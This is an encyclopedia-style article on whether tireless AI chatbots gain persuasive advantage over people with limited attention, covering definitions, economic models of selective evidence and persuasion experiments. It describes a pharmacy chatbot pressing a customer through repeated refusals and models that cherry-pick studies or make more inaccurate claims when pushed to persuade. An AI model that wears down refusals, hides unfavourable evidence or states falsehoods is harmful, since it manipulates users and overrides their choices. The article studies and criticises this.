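# Persuasion by Chatbots That Never Tire, and People Whose Attention Is Limited

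## The claim that a tireless persuader has an advantage

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do, and much of the research on it concerns chatbots. A chatbot can keep arguing for as long as someone keeps replying, and each reply costs its operator almost nothing. The person replying has limited attention and uses some of it on every claim they read, check or answer. Writers on persuasive technology have inferred that this difference gives the chatbot, or its operator, an advantage over both human persuaders and the people it talks to.

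These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, and have then been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. To write a reply, the model processes the conversation so far, along with any standing instructions from the operator, the business that built the product on the model. The tenth reply therefore takes a little more computing than the first, and in very long conversations a model may lose track of what was said earlier, but nothing in this process corresponds to boredom or physical fatigue.

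Suppose a man opens his pharmacy's chatbot to renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. His file shows that he smokes, and before processing the renewal the chatbot suggests a free stop-smoking course. He types "No thanks," and the chatbot replies with 250 words on how the heart recovers after a smoker quits. He writes, "Not now, I just need the refill," and gets 250 words on how little time the course takes. When he writes, "I've tried. It didn't take," the chatbot spends another 250 words explaining that many people who quit for good failed several times first. He writes, "Please just do the prescription." The chatbot then proposes a single introductory session and gives reasons for it. The man types "Fine" and signs up.

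His four refusals total 19 words, while the chatbot's four answers total 1,000, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Every statement in those answers was accurate, and the course would probably do him good. But the transcript doesn't show whether he changed his mind or just wanted his tablets.

### Persuasion, manipulation and how experiments measure them

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgment or exploiting its weaknesses. The listener is the person a persuader is trying to persuade, even in typed conversations.

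*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* defines persuasion more broadly, as any deliberate attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication, including manipulation and deception. Researchers also disagree about whether persuasion requires intent. B. J. Fogg, the Stanford psychologist who helped found the study of persuasive computers, held that it does, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them to. Since machines have no intentions, Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, proposed that they inherit intent from the people who design, distribute or choose to use them. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, dropped the requirement so that their definition would cover cases like that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language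 model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him.

In the pharmacy example, the intent is clear and belongs entirely to the operator. The repetition makes the case hard to classify. The man could inspect and reject each message, and did so four times. If the fourth reply gave him a reason he found good, the chatbot persuaded him. If he agreed because a fifth reply would have been more trouble than a course he could skip, he agreed because his attention was limited, and the exchange looks closer to manipulation even though it contains no false sentence.

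Experimenters cannot separate those two possibilities by observing behaviour alone, which is one reason they usually ask people what they think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and afterwards they rated the same position again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and half ran to six turns or fewer, a turn being one message from the listener and the persuader's reply. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

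The control group matters because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and because any pleasant chat might make them more agreeable. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 52, the effect is 8 percentage points. For comparison, champion-level debaters achieved 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 9.7).

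An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a great deal, so it doesn't show how many changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore counted those people too. Of the participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

This kind of experiment provides less evidence about tirelessness than one might expect. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, participants had agreed to take part, and they gave the second rating as soon as the conversation ended. None of them was trying to get something else done, such as renewing a prescription. A large effect in such a study shows that a chatbot can argue well to people who are willing to listen, but not that it gains anything by persisting after someone has repeatedly refused.

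### An old idea about computers

The idea that computers have an advantage because they do not give up is older than language models. In the late 1990s Fogg and his colleagues called their field "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". Their examples were modest, such as a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a set range, and a computerised doll that demands care, meant to show teenagers what parenthood involves.

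*Persuasive Technology* (Fogg, 2003) lists six advantages of computers over human persuaders. The first is persistence. The others are that computers allow anonymity, handle huge volumes of data, can use many modalities (such as text, sound and video), can scale, and can be everywhere. Fogg's chapter on ethics also lists computers' ability to be "proactively persistent" among the concerns unique to the technology. Two other concerns on that list are that computers can affect people's emotions without being affected by them, and that they control what the user can do next.

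In Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, Fogg recalled that until 2003 he thought the best human persuaders would always outdo the best computers. He said he had since changed his mind for certain contexts. By then, he was more impressed by computers' record-keeping than by their persistence. Websites could log which appeal worked on which customer and use it again.

The persistence that Fogg could observe was mostly repetition. A heart-rate monitor makes the same sound however often its wearer ignores it, and an installation program shows the same box. People learn to dismiss both. A chatbot built on a language model can meet each refusal with a new argument that answers the latest objection, so users can't dismiss the fourth message just because they have read the first. Evidence about reminders and pop-ups may therefore understate what a persistent chatbot can do.

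Burtell and Woodside restated the advantage for conversational AI. They wrote that an AI system has "unlimited social stamina" and might reach people who are so tiring to talk to that a human would give up early. The same stamina might suit it to long interrogations. An AI can also check in with a patient about exercise as often as works best, whereas months may pass between visits to a doctor who gives the same advice. Burtell and Woodside expected persuasive power to move toward those with the money, data and expertise to use such systems.

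They also gave reasons for doubt. A chatbot has no body, and people judge trustworthiness partly by gesture and manner. It has no first-hand experience, so its restaurant review is worth less than a diner's. People may distrust it because the technology is new or because of the company behind it, and nobody knew whether the human habit of conforming to others would extend to private talk with a machine. Each of these could outweigh the advantage of never tiring. Their only figure on how long a chatbot can keep someone talking concerns Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot designed to maximise the number of turns per session. It averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between humans. The numbers come from the developer's own study and describe people who had sought out company, so they show that a chatbot can keep a willing user talking but not that it can persuade a reluctant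 one.

Human persuaders lack a chatbot's stamina and get frustrated. *'Persuasion Fatigue' Is a Unique Form of Social Frustration* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Ditto, 2022) uses the term "persuasion fatigue" for the exasperation of people who explain their case, study the issue, explain it again and get nowhere. Of 600 Americans in the studies, 98% reported having felt it, and 28% said it was the reason they had cut someone out of their lives. The experience is familiar, though these results were early and unpublished, and they rely on people's own accounts of their quarrels.

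Persuasion fatigue makes people stop arguing, and before they stop, it makes them worse at persuading. Ballantyne and colleagues suspect that it keeps persuaders from seeing why their arguments are failing, and their participants listed about three times as many faults in the other side as in themselves. A chatbot does not tire, so it neither stops nor gets worse in this way. But a human persuader's fatigue also helps the listener. It ends arguments that the listener could not politely end, such as one with an uncle at dinner, without anyone having to make a rule.

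### Four properties inside one word

"Tireless" runs together several properties that a persuader can have separately.

*Persistence* is the ability to continue or repeat an appeal without tiring, losing patience or giving up time needed for other things. *Throughput* is how much a persuader writes in a given time. They are easy to confuse because a chatbot has both, but a persuader can have either without the other. A fast writer, for example, may stop at the first refusal. The clearest experimental result so far concerns throughput. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead over coached champion debaters disappeared.

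*Patience* means staying courteous when refused. It is different from persistence, since an angry creditor can persist without it and a good doctor can show it by accepting "no" with a smile. Human persuaders get curt after the third refusal, or save face by pretending that they never cared, while a chatbot's fourth reply can be as courteous as its first. An opinion article in the Gulf Times on the threat of persuasive AI links this to a lack of risk and reciprocity: a company's chatbot risks nothing, emotionally or physically, when it tries to convince someone, and the listener has very little chance of convincing it in return. A user may get it to concede a point, but only momentarily, with no lasting change in its position.

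*Availability* means being able to talk at any hour, and with a great many people at once. It increases the total number of conversations without changing any single one, because campaigns and frauds that once needed a large staff no longer do.

Discussions of tireless chatbots often include three separate strengths: personalisation, which fits the message to the listener; wide knowledge, which supplies more facts; and flattery, which makes the listener feel well disposed. A chatbot could have all three and still drop the subject when asked. An installation program that prompts the user to register every morning has none of them but is still very persistent. Burtell and Woodside's imagined health adviser combines persistence with other strengths, since it can check in at any time and also adjusts its message based on all its other patients. If such an adviser changed people's habits, the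 result would not show which ability was responsible.

Three familiar persuaders help to test these distinctions. The first is a patient tutor who explains fractions for the sixth time. Nobody objects to the tutor's even-tempered persistence, because the pupil or a parent asked for the lessons and the pupil can check the answer. The tutor's low throughput and limited availability are not the reasons. In a related case, which Fogg's scheme calls "autogenous" intent, people adopt a technology to change their own attitudes or behaviour. Persistence is ordinary help when it serves a goal that the listener has chosen. A smoker who told a chatbot to nag him would have no complaint about the four replies.

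A door-to-door seller persists with people who did not ask for a visit, but staying longer at one house leaves less time for others, so a sensible seller gives up after a firm refusal. The seller also visits one house at a time and speaks no faster than the householder can listen. A chatbot does not have these limits, but it exerts less social pressure, because many people find it harder to shut a door on a person than to close a window on a screen. The size of the net effect is not obvious without evidence.

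A very long pamphlet can hold more claims than any conversation, is available at all hours, and does not depend on anyone's stamina or patience. A printer can make a million copies, but a pamphlet cannot answer its reader. *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) distinguishes passive media such as billboards, which stay the same whatever the reader does, from active technologies that respond to the person they are persuading. A pamphlet is passive, and its reader sets the pace and can skip to the end. If a pamphlet with the same facts persuaded people as well as a chatbot did, the facts would explain the effect, leaving little for persistence to explain.

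Fogg warned against reading too much into experiments that make that comparison. He argued that a study can show that one program beats one pamphlet, but the two differ in too many ways for the result to apply to programs and pamphlets in general. He recommended comparing one feature of a computer system with another. Here, that would mean keeping the chatbot the same and varying only whether it returns to a subject after a refusal, how much it writes, or how often it makes contact.

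### The argument in five premises

The case for restraint, spelled out, runs as follows.

1. A chatbot can continue an appeal, or return to it, at almost no cost.
2. Checking its claims, answering them and leaving the conversation all cost the listener attention.
3. This difference in cost makes the chatbot more persuasive.
4. People's ability to recognise persuasion, to resist it and to prepare for it does not make up for the difference.
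5. A party that can press without cost should observe limits on pressing.

Therefore chatbots need norms of restraint.

The first premise, that a chatbot can keep replying at almost no cost, is the least controversial. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour, so a quarter of an hour with one listener cost £35. A few pages of generated text cost an operator far less. But a pharmacy whose chatbot badgers its customers may lose some of them, so the premise holds for the next reply and is less certain for a policy of always replying. The risk of losing customers restrains the pharmacy less if they have no other pharmacy to go to.

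The second premise is well attested for the effort of checking and answering, but doubtful for the effort of leaving. The philosopher Mark Satta, in *Epistemic Exhaustion and the Retention of Power*, describes a fatigue that comes from working out, holding on to or communicating one's beliefs under especially taxing conditions, and argues that powerful people can and do cause it in order to stay powerful. But Burtell and Woodside wrote that an AI can keep a conversation going for as long as its human partner chooses, and a partner who can choose to stop has an easy and complete defence. The man at the pharmacy lacked that defence because closing the window meant going without his tablets. The premise is strong when people have to use the chatbot to get something they need, but fairly weak when they can simply leave.

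Research on the general psychology of persuasion offers mixed evidence on the third premise. Longer exposure to a message often produces more attitude change, and *Non-thoughtful persuasion is a matter of time* reports three studies suggesting that this happens without much thought and affects people less when they are thinking hard. That would favour a persuader who can wait for attention to slacken. However, *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* pools research on the boredom and exhaustion people feel after too many similar messages, and a growing body of this research suggests that such fatigue inhibits persuasion. The main question is whether a chatbot can avoid causing fatigue by varying its arguments, or whether listeners hear four different arguments for one course of action as the same message repeated four times.

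Views differ on the fourth premise. Fogg thought education was the best answer to the ethical problems of persuasive computers, since people who know the tactics can recognise them. Psychologists call this understanding persuasion knowledge. The Gulf Times article is more pessimistic. It argues that protecting a society would mean making each person immune, which it calls impossible, and points out that in the 1960s people formed attachments to the simple chatbot ELIZA although they knew it was a program. Requiring immunity for everyone seems too high a standard, because a defence is worth having if it shrinks the persuader's advantage enough that the remainder no longer matters much. Measurements are needed to tell whether existing defences do this.

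The last premise is a moral claim, so experiments alone cannot establish it. Early work on design ethics helps only partly. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed a golden rule of persuasion: designers should never seek to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. The stop-smoking course easily satisfies this rule, and it also satisfies their rule against misinforming people, since every statement was true. Neither rule limits how long a technology may keep trying to persuade someone. But Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also insisted that ethical scrutiny should centre on methods, and that responsibility lies with the makers and buyers of a technology because the machine can bear none. An argument about persistence can build on those points. Human persuaders have seldom needed an explicit limit on repetition, because tiredness, embarrassment and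 the cost of their time limited them already. Without those constraints, somebody has to decide how much repetition to allow.

If the advice is sound and the listener's life may depend on it, a friend would try again after one polite "no", because giving up can look like indifference. Trying again takes an evening and risks the friendship, so the listener can tell how serious the friend is. The listener can't learn this from a chatbot's fourth reply, because the operator would have sent it to anyone.

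Even if the third premise is false and persistence wins nobody over, the second and fifth still support a more modest conclusion, that a chatbot should not use up people's attention after they have declined. The reason for restraint would then be consideration, and the worry about power would no longer apply. If the third premise is true, the right remedy depends on which property gives the chatbot its advantage. Throughput calls for shorter replies, persistence for a rule about what happens after a refusal, and availability for a limit on how often a chatbot may start the conversation. The wrong remedy may not help, as with the man at the pharmacy, who would still have had to get through four replies to get his tablets even if each had been cut to fifty words.

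## Models of persuasion in which only one side pays to continue

Economists' models of persuasion support premise three, that the chatbot is more persuasive because continuing uses up only the listener's attention, only under certain conditions. These models reduce a conversation to a persuader who supplies evidence, a listener who revises a belief, and a decision at the end. How much the persuader gains from continuing without tiring depends mainly on whether the listener takes into account that the evidence may be selective, can check it, and can leave.

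### A listener who reasons correctly

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a sleep supplement works, and will buy it once she puts the chance at 50%. The seller's chatbot can show her any number of studies at no cost, and can stop at any time. For now, it has to show her every study it looks at. If she reasons correctly, the chatbot will usually fail to persuade her, even though it can continue indefinitely.

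Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. It implies that the average of all the beliefs the woman might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the belief she starts with. If she could predict that the studies would, on average, raise her belief to 30%, she would already have reason to hold that belief.

Suppose her starting belief is *p*, the threshold for buying is *t*, and the chatbot's chance of success is *q*. Her final belief is at least *t* if the chatbot succeeds and at least zero if it fails, so her average final belief is at least *q* × *t*. This average must equal *p*, so *q* can be at most *p*/*t*. Here that is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

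The limit is lower when the claim is false. Suppose she gives each of 100 supplements a 20% chance of working, and 20 of them do work. She buys a supplement only if she comes to think it is at least 50% likely to work, so at least half of those she buys must work. Since only 20 work, she buys at most 20 of the 80 that do not, or 25%. In general, the limit for false claims is *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)/*t*, where *p* is her initial belief and *t* is the belief at which she buys.

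*Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) studies a persuader whose only power is to decide when the information stops. An earlier working paper, *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), gives the example of a committee chair who can keep a discussion going or call a vote. The members know everything the chair knows and understand the chair's motives, but the chair still influences the result by choosing when to call the vote.

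They showed that a belief starting at *p* has a (*p* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*) chance of reaching a high value *H* before a low value *L*. If the supplement chatbot gives up when the woman's belief falls to 10%, it succeeds 25% of the time. If it never gives up, its success rate gets arbitrarily close to 40%. Persistence therefore raises the success rate by up to 15 percentage points, even against a listener who makes no mistakes. If the chatbot had to continue until the truth was clear, it would succeed only 20% of the time.

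The formula does not include the strength of each piece of evidence. When studies are weaker, the chatbot needs more of them to reach either value, but its odds stay the same. A persuader with high throughput would therefore finish sooner, but its odds would be no better.

Brocas and Carrillo also considered a listener who can learn the truth by checking, at some loss to herself. Suppose that a correct choice is worth 1.5 to her, a wrong one nothing, and a safe alternative 1, so that she accepts the claim at a belief of two-thirds. If she starts at 50% and cannot check, a persuader who cares only about acceptance succeeds 75% of the time. If she can check but doing so reduces her payoff by 0.3, she will check unless her belief has reached 80%. The persuader therefore has to keep supplying evidence until it does, and his success rate falls to 62.5%. As the loss from checking shrinks to zero,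 the rate falls towards 50%, which is how often the claim is true. She never checks in this model, because the persuader gives her enough information that checking isn't worthwhile. The attention that checking demands therefore affects how often persuasion succeeds, even when nobody checks.

### A listener who forgets that evidence is selected

Suppose the chatbot now withholds unfavourable studies. Each study is favourable with probability 0.6 if the supplement works and 0.4 if it does not. A listener who takes the reports at face value multiplies her odds that the supplement works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each favourable study. She starts at odds of 0.25 (one to four). Three reports raise the odds to 0.84, a belief of 46%, and a fourth raises them to 1.27, a belief of 56%, so the chatbot needs four favourable studies.

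Suppose the supplement does not work. If the chatbot looks at five studies, the probability that exactly four are favourable is 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or 7.7%, and the probability that all five are is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, so its chance of success is about 9%. With ten studies, the chances of finding zero, one, two or three favourable ones are 0.6%, 4.0%, 12.1% and 21.5%, which leaves about a 62% chance of success. With twenty studies, the chance of finding three or fewer is only 1.6%, so the chance of success is about 98%.

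The table compares this chatbot with one that shows everything. The open chatbot succeeds only if favourable studies at some point outnumber unfavourable ones by four.

| Studies examined | Success with a false claim, all studies shown | Success with a false claim, only favourable studies shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 62% |
| 20 | 14% | 98% |
| No limit | 20% | 100% |

Persistence is dangerous mainly when the listener does not notice that the chatbot is selecting studies. Both chatbots are equally persistent, but going from five studies to twenty adds about 11 points for the open chatbot and about 90 for the selective one. The open chatbot's limit is 20% rather than 25% because the fourth study takes the listener's belief past 50%, to 56%.

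A listener who knew how the chatbot selected its evidence would react very differently, because she would discount its favourable reports more heavily the more studies it had searched. A search through twenty studies almost always turns up four favourable ones, whether or not the supplement works, so four favourable reports from such a search should raise her belief from 20% to only 20.3%. If she knew the chatbot had searched just five studies, the same four reports should raise it to 49%.

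Many people do not make this correction, an error psychologists and economists call selection neglect. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran experiments in which participants had to allow for information they had not seen. Some did so fully, but many stated exactly the beliefs that would follow from ignoring it. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) reports that these two groups together made up a majority of Enke's participants, with no sizeable group in between. A selective persuader would win over the neglectful people nearly every time, but the careful ones much less often. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's results.

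*Mislearning from Censored Data* also suggests that clear reminders that the data are selected make the error less common. An ordinary chatbot reply has no such reminder, since it doesn't show where arguments have been left out.

In theory, a listener can protect herself completely by being suspicious. Brocas and Carrillo, building on work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, considered a persuader who gathers evidence privately and then decides what to reveal. If the listener knows the persuader's aims and can verify whatever it reveals, she can assume that anything missing is unfavourable, and the persuader gains nothing by hiding it. This defence weakens when she does not know how much evidence the persuader has. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) showed that persuaders with large datasets can then drop unfavourable observations until what remains looks like a smaller,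 honest dataset. Persuaders who have little data and a good case reveal everything and are still suspected. A chatbot's user usually has this weaker defence, because she cannot tell how much the model could have said against its own argument.

Finding a persuasive selection is harder when facts affect one another's meaning. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asked whether some subset of a given set of true facts would raise a listener's belief above a threshold. Twenty facts have more than a million subsets. Wojtowicz argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed answer is quick to check, but most computer scientists believe no method can always find one quickly. The published proof has a gap because it treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The result still holds and can be proved another way. Suppose each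 fact answers some objections but also rules out one of the ways the claim could be true. The persuader then needs the smallest set of facts that answers every objection, and finding that set is a well-known NP-complete problem.

This could explain why persuasion has employed so many lawyers and advertisers, and why cheap computation might change that. But the difficulty concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz accepts that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. It is easy in the supplement example, where the chatbot just drops every unfavourable study. "Quick to check" also has a narrow meaning here. The listener can quickly check that the facts she was given support the claim, but to find out whether other facts would support the opposite conclusion, she has to search for herself.

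### A listener who can walk away

In the basic model of Brocas and Carrillo, the listener waits until the persuader has finished. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) lets her decide or leave at any moment, and assumes that listening reduces her payoff. These changes undermine the strategy that succeeded 40% of the time.

If the woman ignores the chatbot and doesn't buy the supplement, she makes the right choice 80% of the time. If she listens until her belief reaches either 50% or zero, she buys 40% of the time and is right in half of those cases, and she declines the other 60% of the time and is always right, which again adds up to 80%. The information was accurate but did not improve her decisions, so if listening takes any of her time or attention, she should leave at once.

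Che and colleagues proved that persuasion can fail completely, however small the burden of continuing, because the listener expects too little information to be worth her time and leaves. A persuader who expects her to leave aims for a quick success with the least evidence that could persuade her, which makes leaving sensible.

The chatbot can keep her listening by giving her more evidence. If she expects it to continue until her belief reaches either 80% or zero, she buys 25% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases. She is always right when she declines, so she makes the right choice 95% of the time. Listening is worthwhile if she values this 15-point improvement more than the time and effort it takes. The chatbot's success rate falls from 40% to 25%, but it cannot do better by stopping when her belief reaches 50%, because she would wait for the rest of the evidence instead of buying.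 When the time and effort involved are very small, the success rate in the model can be zero or anywhere from 20%, where she learns the whole truth, to 40%.

These outcomes can still occur when the conversation is free for the persuader but not for the listener. Che and colleagues note that the listener's willingness to continue then determines how low her belief can fall before the conversation ends. The persuader would always rather go on, so it has to keep her interested. If her belief falls so low that she is about to leave, it may try what they call a "Hail Mary" pitch, a bold claim with a small chance of changing her mind immediately.

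Che and colleagues also assumed that a message with less information takes less effort to process. If each round instead takes the same effort however little it contains, persuasion unravels. Near the end, one more round is not worth the effort, so the listener stops early, which makes the round before it pointless too, and so on back to the start. Chatbot replies are often like this, since 250 words take about a minute to read whether or not they contain anything new. A rational listener who was free to leave would have no reason to stay for an argument she had not asked for. The man at the pharmacy was not free to leave, and how often people are in his position is an empirical question.

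### What an opposing persuader changes

A rival source can protect even a listener who ignores the fact that each side reports only the studies that favour it. Suppose the supplement does not work, and a rival chatbot reports only the unfavourable studies it finds. If each chatbot looks at twenty studies, the seller's chatbot finds eight favourable ones on average and the rival finds twelve unfavourable ones. A listener who takes both at face value multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each favourable study and divides them by 1.5 for each unfavourable one, so her belief that the supplement works correctly falls from 20% to about 5%. But if the rival is a person with time for only five studies, that person finds about three unfavourable ones, and her belief rises to 65%.

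Giving both sides equal space may still leave a listener with the wrong estimate. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, imagined a population in which a fifth of observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only nines, while the other shows only fours. A listener who sees equal numbers of each and averages them gets 6.5. Cao and Sun would instead give the advocates equal numbers of slots, tie each slot to a particular observation in advance, and leave the slot empty if the advocate withholds that observation. In a large sample, the first advocate then fills a fifth of its slots and the other fills four-fifths, so the average comes out at 5. Word limits in a debate between chatbots would not correct the estimate in this way, because each side could fill its whole allowance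 with its rarest and most useful facts.

The rival must also be willing to continue. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models two parties that pay to inform a voter. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) explains that only the party that is behind wants to provide information at any moment. That party gives up when the voter's belief has moved too far against it. The formula from Brocas and Carrillo shows what happens when the parties' costs differ. Suppose a voter's belief in the first party's policy starts at 50%. The first party quits if that belief falls to 20%, and the second quits if it rises to 80%, so each wins half the time. If the first party can now continue for free, it never quits. The second has less hope of outlasting it and might quit at 70%. The first party then wins 0.5/0.7 of the time, or 71%.

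A lower cost therefore helps a side in two ways, because that side provides more information and its opponent provides less. In *Information gatekeepers*, a laboratory test of a similar game, people behaved roughly as predicted, although they often bought more evidence than was optimal in theory. An earlier version of *The War of Information* concludes that raising the lower-cost side's cost benefits the voter, and that the burden of proof in a court should favour the side with higher costs. This is the closest these models come to an argument for restraint, and it applies when the opponent would otherwise give up.

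More competition among persuaders usually helps the listener. Gentzkow and Kamenica found in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) that it tends to increase the information revealed. According to USC, where Brocas and Carrillo worked, their published article shows that competition weakens the advantage of controlling when information stops and can remove it. But Kartik, Lee and Suen showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that an additional persuader can leave the listener worse off when disclosing evidence is costly. Private conversations with a company's chatbot usually have no opposing persuader unless the user asks another chatbot for the opposing case.

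### Where real conversations differ

The models assume that evidence is genuine and that the listener knows how strong it is. A chatbot can make false statements instead of searching for favourable facts. It can also present one fact in several ways. If the four favourable reports in the supplement example all described the same study, the listener should multiply her odds by 1.5 only once, which would raise her probability to 27% rather than 56%. A chatbot can easily repeat evidence this way because it produces text quickly, so the number of claims in a conversation, which researchers have measured, may overstate how much evidence it contains.

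The 40% limit also requires the listener's starting belief to be accurate. If only 5% of the supplements that she rates at 20% actually work, the open chatbot can succeed at most about 29% of the time. The 25% limit for false claims still holds, because it depends only on how much her odds must rise. They must rise fourfold, and honest evidence for a false claim raises them that much at most a quarter of the time.

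These models assume that a listener accepts a claim once her belief in it reaches a threshold *t*, and that pestering her does not change *t*. The fixed threshold is the most doubtful assumption for a persistent chatbot, because people also agree to things to end a conversation. When they do, persistence lowers *t* without changing what they believe. If a listener's starting belief is 20%, lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% raises the chatbot's maximum chance of success from 40% to 80%. If the threshold falls to 20%, the chatbot needs no evidence.

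## Whether speed or staying power makes AI more persuasive

In the models just described, a persuader who produces evidence faster finishes sooner but wins no more often. That result depends on the conversation lasting as long as the persuader likes. Real conversations end after a few minutes, and many listeners forget that the persuader chose the evidence, so presenting more of it in that time could persuade more people. The best evidence on this comes from two sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They suggest that speed accounts for most of AI's lead over human persuaders, but they barely test AI's staying power.

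### One message or a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, and no conversation went past ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

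Some participants read a 200-word message written by the AI instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people by 3.60 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues put these gains at 41% and 52%, although 2.94 points on a base of 6.1 would be 48%.

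A seven-turn conversation usually contains far more than 200 words, so the extra persuasion could come from the back-and-forth or just from the extra text. Telling these apart would require the pamphlet test described earlier, with a pamphlet as long as the conversation.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single message. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about politics in the classroom. Some participants read one generic message, and others read one tailored to their background. A third group had a six-turn argument with the model, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. Most treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The six-turn argument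 did about as well as the generic message, and the interview often did worst.

Argyle and colleagues could have detected a difference of about 2 points, smaller than either gap in Hackenburg's experiments, so sample size does not explain the disagreement. A likelier explanation is that they kept the core arguments much the same in every condition. If conversation persuades mainly by delivering more information, six turns on the same case should add little. They also used an older model, and their exchanges lasted a few minutes at most. They warned that longer or repeated contact might work differently.

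This is still one of the few experiments that randomly assigned listeners to either one message or several rounds of argument. The additional rounds made no measurable difference.

### The number of claims

In the 2025 experiments, each model randomly received one of eight instructions. The most effective, to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to draw out the listener's views first or appeal to their moral values were less effective than the simple instruction.

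Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points. The chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation there, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%.

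False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its inaccuracies increased slightly, but its persuasiveness did not. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to keep adding claims runs short of accurate ones.

Researchers disagree about whether instructing a model to provide information makes it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people, and it produced no overall gain. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points with the instruction and 17 without it. For GPT-5, the instruction cut the effect from 20 points to 11.

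An AI model also rated 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no link with attitude change. Suggesting concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link, and rebutting the user was linked to less change. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative when the user already agrees, and more likely to rebut a user who is resisting.

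Chen and colleagues measured how prominent sources and numbers were on a scale from 1 to 5 but did not count claims, so their result does not refute the link between claims and persuasion. It does show that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive, and that the 2025 finding may not hold for every model.

### AI against people paid to win

The 2026 experiments compared AI with people who had strong reasons to do well. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, and did not tell the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

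| Persuaders | Number | Selection, pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament; £24 an hour | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each (median); £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
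| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international contests; £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation that was larger the more effective they were relative to AI. The debaters even chose the issues. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the average for AI.

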